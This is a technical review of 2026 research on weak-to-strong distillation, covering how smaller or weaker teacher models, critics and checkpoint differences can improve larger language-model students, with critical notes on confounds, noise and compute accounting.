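Yuan and colleagues argue that well-formed reasoning matters more than a teacher's size or accuracy. Their best evidence is a comparison between a 1.5B teacher trained with reinforcement learning and a 32B teacher trained without it. The large teacher scored 42.5% on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions problems, and the small one scored 27.5%. But the 7B student scored 71.2 on MATH after learning from the small teacher and 67.2 after learning from the large one. Among teachers trained without reinforcement learning,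 increasing the size from 1.5B to 32B didn't meaningfully improve the student.

The students trained only on wrong answers also improved, by 13 to 17 points on average. A long solution with a wrong final answer may still consist mostly of sensible steps, from which the student can learn to set out a problem and work through it. Training on correct solutions gave scores 3 to 7 points higher in every row of the table, so correctness does matter. However, the comparison is confounded because the two sets contain different problems, and the teacher presumably failed on the harder ones. A fairer test would use problems for which the teacher had produced both a right and a wrong solution.

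Stronger teachers brought diminishing returns. On MATH, replacing a 1.5B teacher with a 7B one raised the 32B student's score from 70.2 to 81.6, but a 32B teacher added only 0.4 more. The teachers themselves scored 59.0, 77.8 and 82.2, so the student levelled off roughly where they did, and close to the 82.2 it reached through direct reinforcement learning. This is a good reason for developers to try a small teacher first, though a teacher with a much higher score might still help.

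#### How much the checker could explain

This procedure uses a checker twice. The filter on final answers is the easier use to measure, because "correct only" can be compared with "all solutions". The filter accounts for 5.2 points of the 7B student's 20.1-point gain, 3.2 of the 14B student's 17.3 and 1.1 of the 32B student's 20.9.

The rest of the gain came through teachers trained with a checker, and the comparison with the untrained 32B teacher suggests that this training made their solutions useful. The gain may reflect little new knowledge. Before training, the 7B student scored 14.1% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%, so it was probably failing to give its answers in a usable form. Reaching 25% on GPQA would alone add 2.2 points to its five-test average.

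The experiments lack a control in which the student trains on its own correct solutions, filtered by the same checker. If that worked as well, the weak teacher would be unnecessary. The other argument for the method is that it saves training time. Yuan and colleagues report that fine-tuning the 7B student on the teacher's correct solutions took 1/25 as long as direct reinforcement learning. But they took their teachers from an existing collection, so the comparison seems to leave out the time spent on the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher.

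### Next-token probabilities during pretraining

A written solution shows one token at each position. The teacher's probabilities also show which other tokens it considered plausible. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, used these probabilities while pretraining students from scratch, with a loss that mixes real text and the teacher:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

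$L_{\text{text}}$ is the usual pretraining loss on the real next token, and $L_{\text{teacher}}$ is the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's, averaged over positions. The mixing weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0 (ordinary pretraining) to 1 (pure imitation of the teacher).

Suppose real text continues a phrase with "rain" 80% of the time, but a weak teacher gives "rain" a probability of 50%. With unlimited text, the student would learn a weighted average of the two. At $\alpha=0.2$ that is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%, and at $\alpha=1$ it is 50%. The student inherits a fraction $\alpha$ of the teacher's error, so a worse teacher needs a lower weight.

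By this reasoning, the best weight would be zero if text were unlimited. When text is limited, giving a flawed teacher a small weight can help, probably because each passage shows only one of the ways it could have continued, while the teacher's probabilities summarize what it learned from many similar passages.

Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers, each with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 10 to 300 billion tokens of text each. The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. They measured accuracy on 15 multiple-choice tests, and perplexity on held-out text from the training source and on 11 other collections. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. The table shows the percentage improvement over ordinary pretraining. The first three columns of results use the best of six weights, from 0.2 to 1, for each measure.

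| Teacher (parameters, tokens) | Perplexity, same source | Perplexity, other sources | Accuracy | Perplexity, same source, at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7B, 10B | −2.9% | −3.2% | −0.5% | −68.7% |
| 0.7B, 30B | −1.2% | −0.5% | +1.3% | −31.6% |
| 1.7B, 50B | +1.0% | +3.5% | +1.5% | −5.9% |
| 1.7B, 300B | +3.3% | +7.6% | +4.3% | +1.6% |
| 8B, 30B | +3.2% | +5.4% | +4.3% | +1.4% |
| 8B, 100B | +4.2% | +8.9% | +3.2% | +3.8% |
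| 8B, 300B | +4.0% | +7.2% | +2.8% | +3.9% |

In the third row, the teacher and student have the same size, design and amount of text, and differ only in random seed. The student still improves on all three measures, much as the born-again networks did. With a single weight of 0.2 for everything, the gains are 1.0%, 3.0% and 1.5%.

These percentages are relative, so a 1.5% gain on a baseline accuracy of 40.1% is only about 0.6 points, which is within the range of chance. In the study, two ordinarily trained 3.8B models that differ only in their random seed score 42.9% and 42.2%, a relative difference of 1.7%. The accuracy gain from the 0.7B teacher with 30 billion tokens, which the paper presents as its most striking result, is smaller than that, and both perplexity measures got worse. The same-size student's improvement on other sources is more convincing, because perplexity there differed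 by less than 1% between seeds.

The same caution applies where a stronger teacher was no better. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the 1.7B teacher gave the largest accuracy gain, 4.3%, compared with 3.5% for the 3.8B teacher and 2.8% for the 8B teacher, but these gaps are small next to the noise. A firmer sign is that the 8B teacher's benefit on other sources fell from 8.9% to 7.2% as its training went from 100 to 300 billion tokens. Lu and Liu attribute this to a poor match between a large, heavily trained teacher and a small student. It seems safest to conclude that the benefit levels off as teachers get stronger.

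#### What the real text contributes

The baseline trained without a teacher saw the same text in the same order, so the text alone can't explain an improvement over it. But the weaker teachers helped only when combined with the text. At $\alpha=1$, the same-size student did worse than ordinary pretraining on every measure, by 5.9%, 5.6% and 0.9%. A developer with a weak teacher but no trustworthy text should therefore not expect these gains.

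Training on more text would also have improved the model more. An ordinary 1.7B model trained on 100 billion tokens instead of 50 had about 8% lower perplexity on the same source and 11% lower on the others, with about 4.5% higher accuracy. Training a same-size teacher takes as much compute as training on those extra 50 billion tokens, and running the teacher adds to that. The method makes sense when the teacher already exists, say from the previous generation of models, or when no more good text is available.

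### Switching distillation off once the student catches up

Lu and Liu kept the mixing weight fixed throughout training. A weak teacher should be most useful at the start, though, when the student knows even less than it does. Li, Chai and Heide (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation Accelerates Visual Learning*, built a method for image models around this idea. They add a distillation term to the ordinary loss:

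$$L=L_{\text{labels}}+\gamma\,\lambda(u)\,L_{\text{teacher}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed scale and $u$ is the stage of training. The weight $\lambda(u)$ rises, stays level and then decays. If the student matches or beats the teacher's validation score at two checks in a row, the weight drops to zero for good and training continues on the correct labels alone.

The largest speed-up was on ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 student, which ends at about 77% accuracy, learned from a smaller ResNet-18 with 70.7%. With the Muon optimiser, the student reached 65% after 4 passes through the data instead of the 19 needed in ordinary training, a speed-up of 4.75 times. The speed-up was 2.9 times with the more common AdamW and 1.6 times with plain stochastic gradient descent. The 4.75 figure applies only to the first part of training, since both runs finish well above 65%.

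The method had little effect on final classification accuracy, changing the best result by between −0.6 and +0.6 points across 11 comparisons, with an average of about +0.1. The results for other tasks look better. One object detector finished with a score of 30.7 instead of 22.6 and another with 36.7 instead of 36.0, and two image generators also ended with better scores. But the detectors trained on only 5,000 images, and the paper describes its generation results as "selected positive cases". If those runs were still improving when they stopped, the better final scores may only reflect faster early training, which longer runs could check.

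Li and colleagues recommend a teacher that scores up to 15% below the student's final level, in relative terms. With a much weaker teacher on ImageNet, the student took 37 passes to reach 65%, rather than 19. For one detector, they separately tested three checkpoints of the same teacher, which scored 12.8, 19.5 and 26.2. The middle checkpoint cut the time to reach a target score from 10 passes to 6, while the other two cut it only to 9.

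Both the method and the baseline use correct labels throughout training. These labels account for almost all of the final accuracy, while the teacher accounts for the faster start. The stopping rule also needs correct labels, so the method suits a developer who wants to save compute but is of little use to one who has only the weak teacher to rely on. The experiments don't test whether language models would benefit in the same way, although early distillation would be easy to add to Lu and Liu's setup.

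### An old checkpoint as the weak reference

The easiest weak model to obtain is an earlier version of the student. *Weak-Driven Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the SPIN group) uses one to continue SFT after it has stalled. Once a model gives the right token a probability of 99%, the training signal at that position is nearly gone. The paper's method, WMSS, restores some of that signal by blending in a less certain model.

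A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token, then converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. WMSS mixes the logits of the two models and trains on the result:

$$z_{\text{mix}}=\lambda z_{\text{strong}}+(1-\lambda)z_{\text{weak}},\qquad L=-\log \mathrm{softmax}(z_{\text{mix}})_y$$

The strong model is the student after a first round of SFT, the weak one starts as the base model from before it, and $y$ is the correct next token. With a step size of $\eta$, the approximate changes to the strong model's logits are

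$$\Delta z_{y}=\eta\lambda\,\big(1-P_{\text{mix}}(y)\big),\qquad \Delta z_{k}=-\eta\lambda\,P_{\text{mix}}(k)$$

for the correct token $y$ and each wrong token $k$. The more probability the mixture gives a wrong token, the harder training pushes it down. After training, the developer discards the weak model, so the student costs no more to run.

Suppose two tokens are plausible at some position, and the strong model gives the right one 99% while the weak model gives it 60%. With $\lambda=0.5$, averaging the logits yields a mixture of about 92% to 8%. Ordinary SFT would push the wrong token's logit down with a gradient of 0.01. Under WMSS the gradient is 0.5 × 0.076, or 0.038, which is almost four times as large. But the factor of 0.5 can cancel the benefit. If the weak model gives the right token 98%, the gradient is about 0.007, which is smaller than under SFT. The paper's main theorem covers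 only the mixture's probabilities and leaves this factor out.

#### Results and their noise

The training examples came from a large collection of reasoning solutions distilled from other models. WMSS and ordinary SFT both trained for two passes.

| Base model | Mathematics, SFT | Mathematics, WMSS | Code, SFT | Code, WMSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.5 | 56.2 | 47.1 | 48.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.1 | 69.1 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
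| Qwen3-8B | 66.7 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 77.6 |

The direction is consistent, but the size of the gain is uncertain. When the researchers varied $\lambda$ for the 4B model, its average over six mathematics tests was 73.6 at 0.58, 69.7 at 0.6 and 72.7 at 0.7. The dip at 0.6 is probably noise, since there is no good reason for it, and it is nearly as large as the gain over SFT. At $\lambda=0.5$, the setting used for the main results, the model averaged 74.4 in this sweep but 72.3 in the main results on the same six tests. The researchers also used scores on AIME 2025 and MATH to compare settings for choosing examples, and both tests appear in the main results.

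WMSS also samples training examples according to how uncertain the two models are about them, giving most of the weight to those where SFT has made the model more certain. On three mathematics tests, this selection alone raised the 4B model from 54.1 to 56.3, and the full method raised it to 59.9. So up to 2.2 of the 5.8 points gained may not come from mixing logits.

The example solutions are the other signal. SFT also used them, so they don't by themselves explain the difference between the two methods. But every WMSS update raises the probability of a token from those solutions, and the weak model affects only how strongly the student learns each token. WMSS therefore gets more out of good demonstrations, and bad ones would do correspondingly more harm.

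It isn't clear that the old checkpoint's particular mistakes matter. On a sample of training examples, the base model's top probability averaged 0.83, against 0.85 for the model after SFT, so the two began about equally confident. Joint training updates both models, and by the end the weak model's average had fallen to 0.53. The student may benefit from training with any less confident model. Setting all the weak model's logits to zero would test this, because it flattens the student's own distribution without using an old checkpoint. The researchers did run a partial control, adding random noise to the inputs, which scored 65.0 on mathematics with the 4B model, against 69.1 for WMSS.

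### Criticism in place of answers

A weak model that can't solve a problem may still detect that a solution skips a case. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the weak model only to suggest a useful direction for revision. The weak model doesn't have to provide an answer or decide whether the student's answer is right.

The first experiments involved no training. The strong model answered, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, criticism from a 3.8B model raised a 14B model's accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1%. On the hardest part of GPQA, accuracy rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. With a different pair of models on 60 AIME problems, the score rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a gain of two problems.

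The gains look larger under pass@16, which counts a question as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct. On GPQA, that score rose from 83.8% to 90.4%. But random guessing among four options would be right at least once in 16 tries about 99% of the time, so a model can raise its pass@16 on a multiple-choice test by varying its answers as well as by improving them. Criticism may only have made the model change its answer more often.

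Jin and colleagues also tested whether the quality of the criticism matters. They used the correct answers to identify helpful critiques, which had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and harmful critiques, which had done the reverse. They then gave each kind to the strong model with its other attempts. With four attempts on GPQA, the score was 80.3% with helpful critiques, 68.2% with harmful ones and 74.8% with none. On IFEval, however, even harmful critiques gave much better results than none. Part of the benefit there must come from having a second chance to answer, and the study has no baseline in which the strong model revises without a critique.

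#### Training on the criticism

To make the improvement permanent, they train the student to behave as though it had already read the critique:

1. The student writes eight answers to a question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The student revises each answer in the light of its critique.
3. A critique is kept only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful by a set rubric.
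4. A frozen copy of the student that sees the critique scores every token of the original answer. The student, which doesn't see it, learns to match those probabilities.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the cycle repeats.

For a question $x$, an original answer $y$ and a critique $f$, the loss is

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

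Both distributions come from the same model, because the teacher in this step is the student with a hint. Everything the teacher passes on, apart from the hint, was already in the student.

On IFEval, the 14B student's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. This gain was about two thirds of the gain from live criticism. The result on science questions is much less reliable. A 4B student with a 1.7B critic trained on 129 GPQA questions and was tested on 121 others. Its average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The peak gain amounts to about five questions, and the researchers identified the peak from the test scores.

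The third step requires someone to know the correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of supervising models whose work nobody can check. Checking answers for correctness is a strong training signal in its own right, and it could account for the whole gain. A critique can pass the filter without changing anything, because an answer that was already correct passes if it stays correct after revision. The rubric is meant to catch critiques that contribute nothing, but the study doesn't measure how well it works.

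Two more runs would separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of the correctness check. One would train the same student on the same questions by reinforcement learning, with the answer key and no critic. The other would keep the whole procedure but replace each critique with a fixed request to check the work again. If the student trained with the weak critic outperformed the students from both runs, the critiques would have to contain something useful. For a developer without an answer key, it is more important to test filtering by the rubric alone, without the correctness check, because harmful critiques lowered GPQA scores even without training.

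## Transferring what a weaker model learned in training

In on-policy distillation, a teacher scores every token the student writes. This can make the student worse if the teacher is weak. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher. JustRL-1.5B is a smaller model that had already been through reinforcement learning and scored 51.3% on AIME 2024. The student's score on the same test fell from 56.7% to about 50%.

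The loss explains the fall. It adds up the KL divergence between student and teacher at each position of the student's own answer:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the student and $p_T$ is the teacher. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher. If the student gives the right next token a probability of 80% and the teacher gives it 60%, training pushes the student down to 60%. Some teachers make mistakes that their students can't represent, but a 7B student can closely imitate a 1.5B teacher, including its mistakes.

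The same pull helps a student that starts below its teacher. The table also includes results for an 8B student from Yu and colleagues, and for 14B and 30B students from *Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The 30B model is a mixture of experts, which uses only part of its network for each token.

| Student | Mathematics tests | Student before | Teacher | After plain on-policy distillation |
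|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 51.3 | about 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | Four | 17.0 | 48.8 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Seven | 27.3 | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Seven | 28.0 | 56.1 | 51.2 |

None of the four students finished more than 0.1 points above its teacher. A developer can therefore roughly predict the outcome by testing the teacher and the untrained student first. If the student already scores higher, plain on-policy distillation will probably lower its score.

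### The policy shift as a reward

Feng and colleagues' alternative, Direct-OPD, uses two checkpoints of the weak model, from before and after its reinforcement learning. The policy shift is the difference between their log-probabilities for an answer:

$$\Delta(x,y)=\log p_T(y\mid x)-\log p_{0}(y\mid x)$$

Here $p_0$ is the weak model before reinforcement learning. The shift is positive for answers that training made more likely and negative for those it made less likely. The preferences the weak model had before training cancel out.

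The argument for treating this shift as a reward starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each prompt, such training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Now define a new distribution

$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

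with $Z(x)$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r=\beta\log(p^*/p_0)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the second is highest when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the optimum. If reinforcement learning took the weak model all the way there, its policy shift is

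$$\Delta(x,y)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect which answers the shift favours. DPO uses the same identity to train a model from preferences. Direct-OPD uses it in reverse, to recover a reward from two models.

The student then maximises the shift, with a penalty of strength $\alpha$ for moving away from its own starting point $p_S$. This objective has the same form as the one above, so its optimum does too:

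$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_S(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Suppose only two next tokens are possible, A and B, and A is right.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model before reinforcement learning | 30% | 70% |
| Weak model after reinforcement learning | 60% | 40% |
| Student before distillation | 80% | 20% |
| Student after plain on-policy distillation | 60% | 40% |
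| Student after Direct-OPD, α = 1 | 93% | 7% |

The policy shift is log(0.6/0.3) = 0.69 for A and log(0.4/0.7) = −0.56 for B. Rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B would produce the same difference, 1.25, with $\beta=0.8$. Direct-OPD multiplies the student's probabilities by the same ratios, 2 and 0.57, which gives 1.6 and 0.11, or 93% and 7% after rescaling. With a stronger penalty of $\alpha=2$, A's probability would be 88%.

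The method transfers bad lessons just as readily. If reinforcement learning had wrongly lowered the weak model's probability for A from 30% to 15%, the student's would fall from 80% to 62%.

Real training departs from this derivation in several ways. Feng and colleagues used no KL penalty when they trained weak models themselves, and neither did Yu and colleagues. With $\beta=0$, the formula no longer holds, and the size of the shift depends partly on how long training ran. Direct-OPD also credits each token only with its own shift, ignoring what it leads to later, and considers only the student's 16 most probable tokens. The derivation is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't guarantee that the shift measures answer quality.

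### What Direct-OPD achieved

Feng and colleagues transferred the shifts of two weak models. Both had 1.5 billion parameters but came from different training pipelines.

| Weak model after reinforcement learning | Student | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL (51.3 and 37.5) | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| JustRL | Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |
| JustRL | R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
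| QuestA (72.5 and 62.3) | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 59.0 | 36.8 → 43.1 |
| QuestA | R1-Distill-7B | 56.3 → 61.2 | 39.5 → 44.0 |

The rows for Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-7B with JustRL are the most interesting, because both students began above their teacher on both tests and still gained 3.2 to 8.3 points. Some of these gains are close to the noise of a 30-problem test, though all ten comparisons favour the method. The researchers also compared training settings on the same two tests, so the figures may be somewhat too high.

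The teacher's final score was a poor predictor of how much the student gained. QuestA scored over 20 points higher than JustRL on both tests, but the 7B student gained less from QuestA than from JustRL, and Qwen3-1.7B gained about the same from each teacher. JustRL may have suited the 7B student better because both descend from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

#### Compute

Transferring JustRL's shift to Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on 8 A100 GPUs. Feng and colleagues compare this with another project, Polaris, which trained the same model directly with reinforcement learning and took at least a week on 32 GPUs to reach a similar score. The comparison leaves out the compute used to train JustRL.

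Another, fairer experiment counted the time for both training the weak model and transferring what it learned. Reinforcement learning for 1,500 steps on 32 GPUs took about 160 hours for a 1.5B model and about 320 hours for a 7B one. The transfer added only four hours, so the two stages together took about half as long as training the 7B model directly. When the weak model had trained for at least 600 steps, the 7B student also scored higher on AIME 2025 than a 7B model trained directly for a comparable time. It is unclear whether direct training would have caught up with a longer run or better settings. The case for transfer is stronger when several students can share one weak model, because each extra student adds only four hours.

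#### When the signal fails

Direct-OPD worked best when training answers were limited to about 2,000 tokens, although test answers could run to nearly 32,000. After 40 steps with a 6,000-token limit, Qwen3-1.7B had moved further in the direction of the weak model's shift but scored 45.6 on the AIME tests, compared with 48.8 under the shorter limit. Feng and colleagues suspect that the later parts of long answers differ too much from what the weak model usually writes, so its probabilities there, and the difference between its two checkpoints, may be unreliable.

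A weak KL penalty causes a similar problem, because it lets the student drift towards text that is very improbable under both checkpoints. A token whose probability rises from 0.001% to 0.01% has a shift of 2.3, over three times that of a token that rises from 30% to 60%. The student could then spend much of its training on meaningless differences. If the penalty is too strong, the student can't follow the shift at all.

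The best penalty differed between pairs of models. This makes sense, because the size of the shift depends on how the weak model was trained, which can't be determined from the two checkpoints alone. Feng and colleagues therefore adjust $\alpha$ during training. They raise it by 1% when the average shift over the student's likely tokens is positive and lower it by 1% when it is negative, keeping $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 2.5.

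A higher average shift did not reliably come with higher accuracy. A developer therefore can't choose settings by watching the training reward, and needs to test them on some problems with known answers.

### Adding the difference to the student's own model

W2S-OPD, from Yu and colleagues, uses the difference between two weak models to build a better teacher. At each position it adds this difference to the logits of a frozen copy of the student:

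$$p_{\text{proxy}}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\text{base}}+\gamma\,(z_{+}-z_{-})\big)$$

Here $z_{\text{base}}$ comes from the frozen copy, $z_+$ and $z_-$ from the better and the worse weak model, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the addition. Ordinary on-policy distillation then trains the student to match this proxy teacher on the student's own answers.

Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the formula is equivalent to

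$$p_{\text{proxy}}\;\propto\;p_{\text{base}}\left(\frac{p_+}{p_-}\right)^{\gamma}$$

For a single token, this is the optimum of Direct-OPD with $\gamma=1/\alpha$. In the example above, the proxy teacher with $\gamma=1$ would also give A a probability of 93%. The main practical difference is that Yu and colleagues don't require the better weak model to have been trained with reinforcement learning. They tried three contrast pairs with the same 8B student, which initially scored 17.0 on mathematics and 57.6 on code.

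| Better model | Worse model | Student on mathematics | Student on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after reinforcement learning | The same 4B before it | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| 4B shown a correct solution hint | The same 4B shown a wrong one | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The reinforcement-learning pair gave by far the largest gain, but its mathematics expert was weak only in size. On code, the student scored just below the expert's 61.5, beating it on one of the three tests and trailing it on the other two.

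Plain on-policy distillation, which uses the expert directly as the teacher, scored 46.5 on mathematics and 58.7 on code, 5.3 and 2.2 points lower than distillation from the proxy teacher. Running three frozen models instead of one made each training step only 20% slower, because generating the student's answers takes most of the time. Training on mathematics and code together, with the matching expert for each problem, gave scores of 52.1 and 61.1, so combining the subjects did no apparent harm.

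Both models in the size pair score below the student, and a bigger difference between them worked better. Replacing the 0.6B model with a 1.7B one reduced the student's final mathematics score from 23.0 to 21.7. The hint pair requires reference solutions, which makes its 1.4-point gain on mathematics less impressive. The part of the text that states the final answer contained 16.4% of the tokens this pair strengthened most, but only 3.8% of all tokens. Much of the pair's signal may therefore have concerned which answer to give rather than how to find it.

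The strength of the addition, $\gamma$, also needs tuning. The student did worse than with plain on-policy distillation when $\gamma$ was small, and its scores on most tests declined when $\gamma$ was large. Yu and colleagues used 1.0 for mathematics and 0.75 for code.

### What thinking mode would have scored

After training, Yu and colleagues' 8B student scored 68.9 on AIME 2024 and 60.1 on AIME 2025 in non-thinking mode. They don't report its scores with thinking switched on, but results for a smaller model give a good idea of them.

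In Feng and colleagues' experiments, an untrained Qwen3-4B scored 72.5 and 65.6 on the same two tests. Yu and colleagues report 21.6 and 19.9 for Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode, so the higher scores almost certainly come from thinking mode. The two groups sampled answers differently, but this difference is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points.

A 4B model with thinking on therefore appears to score higher than an 8B model trained with W2S-OPD. With thinking on, the untrained 8B model would presumably do at least as well as the 4B, so much of the 8B model's improvement in non-thinking mode may come from bringing out reasoning it already had. Its science scores fit this explanation. After training on mathematics alone, it rose from 38.9 to 56.5 on the hardest part of GPQA, which would be surprising if it had mainly learned new mathematics.

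Such training could still be worthwhile if it achieved similar accuracy to thinking mode with much shorter answers. A developer should test this by comparing the trained model with the original in thinking mode at the same average number of tokens per answer. The same comparison matters for Hou and colleagues' results, where the untrained student models averaged only 26 to 28 on mathematics. Feng and colleagues' gains for Qwen3-4B are smaller, but the baseline was already strong.

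### When early and late training disagree

Comparing a weak model before and after reinforcement learning can hide what happened in between. Suppose one token's log-probability rises by 2 in the first half of training and falls by 1 in the second, while another's rises by 0.5 in each half. Both end up 1 higher, so Direct-OPD treats them alike, although the second half of training partly undid the first token's rise.

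Hou and colleagues' method, Waypoint-OPD, uses a third checkpoint from the middle of the weak model's training to distinguish these cases. For each position in the student's answer, it works as follows:

1. Take the student's 16 most probable next tokens, with their probabilities $q$ rescaled to add up to 1.
2. Compute how much each token's log-probability changed in the early part of training and in the late part.
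3. Subtract the average change, weighted by $q$, from each set of changes. Call the results $u$ for the early part and $v$ for the late part.
4. Measure how far $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction, and multiply the overall shift by the result:

$$g=\max\left(0,\;\frac{\sum_a q(a)\,u(a)\,v(a)}{\sqrt{\sum_a q(a)\,u(a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_a q(a)\,v(a)^2}}\right)$$

The multiplier $g$, which Hou and colleagues call a gate, is 1 when the two sets of changes point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are opposed or unrelated. If either set of changes is almost zero, the method leaves the shift unchanged. It then rescales the signals in each batch so that the gates don't make them too small overall.

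The weak model was Qwen3-4B, with checkpoints from before training and after 600 and 1,200 steps. The final checkpoint averaged 56.1 on seven mathematics tests and 55.4 on five measures of code.

| Student | Subject | Before | Plain on-policy distillation | Direct-OPD | Waypoint-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Mathematics | 26.0 | 51.0 | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| 14B | Mathematics | 27.3 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 59.2 |
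| 30B | Mathematics | 28.0 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 57.9 |
| 8B | Code | 41.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 53.3 |
| 14B | Code | 47.7 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 57.8 |
| 30B | Code | 50.3 | 51.9 | 56.4 | 57.5 |

Waypoint-OPD beat Direct-OPD in every row, but only by 1.2 to 2.7 points. Repeating the runs with other seeds would show how much of the gain is reliable. Waypoint-OPD adds little computation, just one more scoring pass by a frozen weak model, but the developer must have kept a checkpoint from the middle of the weak model's training.

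The best evidence for the gate comes from experiments that removed or shuffled it. Without the gate, the 8B student averaged 53.5 on mathematics, about the same as with Direct-OPD. With the gates shuffled among positions in the same batch, it averaged only 51.2. Shuffling kept the same gate values, so the benefit depends on which positions have their signal weakened, not just on how much the signal is weakened overall.

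A reversal isn't always a reason to discard a change. Reinforcement learning might raise a good token's probability from 30% to 90%, then lower it to 60%. The net change is still an improvement, but the gate could remove it because the late change opposed the early one. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee that a change is useful. Developers can test whether the gate helps on problems with known answers.

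### Using the shift to speed up reinforcement learning

The methods so far train the student to follow the weak model's shift. Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, instead let a checker decide what is right and use the shift only to speed up learning. Their method, on-policy reverse distillation (OPRD), changes the updates of ordinary reinforcement learning:

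1. The student writes several answers, and the checker marks them. The reinforcement-learning algorithm then works out how the student's logits should change at each token. Call this update $g_t$.
2. The weak model's two checkpoints score the same text. Their difference in logits, after subtracting its average and scaling it to length 1, gives a direction $d_t$.
3. The number $u_t=d_t\cdot g_t$ measures how much of the update lies along that direction.
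4. OPRD enlarges this part of the update and leaves the rest unchanged:

$$\tilde g_t=g_t+\lambda\,u_t\,d_t$$

With the default setting of $\lambda=0.5$, OPRD increases an update's component along $d_t$, the weak model's direction, by half. If an update has a component of 3 along $d_t$ and 4 at right angles to it, OPRD changes these to 4.5 and 4. If the component along $d_t$ is −3, because the checker favours the opposite of what the weak model learned, it becomes −4.5, and the student moves away from the weak model faster than it otherwise would.

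Enlarging only the updates that agreed with the weak model raised scores quickly at first, but answers then grew towards the length limit and scores fell. Enlarging only the updates that disagreed soon reduced scores to almost zero. OPRD enlarges the agreeing updates from the start and phases in the disagreeing ones, which are less reliable while the student's answers are still poor.

#### Does it keep the checker's optimum?

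Multiplying one part of an update by 1.5 and leaving the other unchanged gives a zero update exactly when the original update is zero. Plain distillation lacks this property because its loss keeps pulling the student towards the teacher even when the checker gives no reason to change.

Park and colleagues' proof treats the logits of a fixed answer as if each could change independently. In a real network, all tokens share parameters, so their updates can cancel. Suppose two tokens push a shared parameter by +1 and −1, and OPRD enlarges only the first push, to +1.5. The parameter moves by +0.5, although ordinary reinforcement learning would not have moved it. The researchers acknowledge this limit. OPRD doesn't use the weak model as a target, but it doesn't guarantee that a full network will end up where reinforcement learning alone would have taken it.

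#### Fewer updates

Park and colleagues compared OPRD with reinforcement learning alone and plain on-policy distillation. The scores after training are averages over five checkpoints.

| Task and model sizes | Teacher | Student before | Reinforcement learning alone | Plain on-policy distillation | OPRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B to 8B | 38.7 | 26.0 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 51.9 |
| Logic puzzles and similar tasks, 4B to 8B | 44.7 | 5.0 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 55.2 |
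| Code, 8B to 14B | 38.2 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| Visual tool use, 3B to 7B | 67.7 | 54.8 | 64.4 | 65.6 | 67.5 |

These figures are averages over checkpoints, so they reflect how fast the model learned as well as its final score. OPRD reached the teacher's level with 33 to 67% fewer updates than reinforcement learning alone. Each update took about 12% longer, so training time was roughly 25 to 63% shorter.

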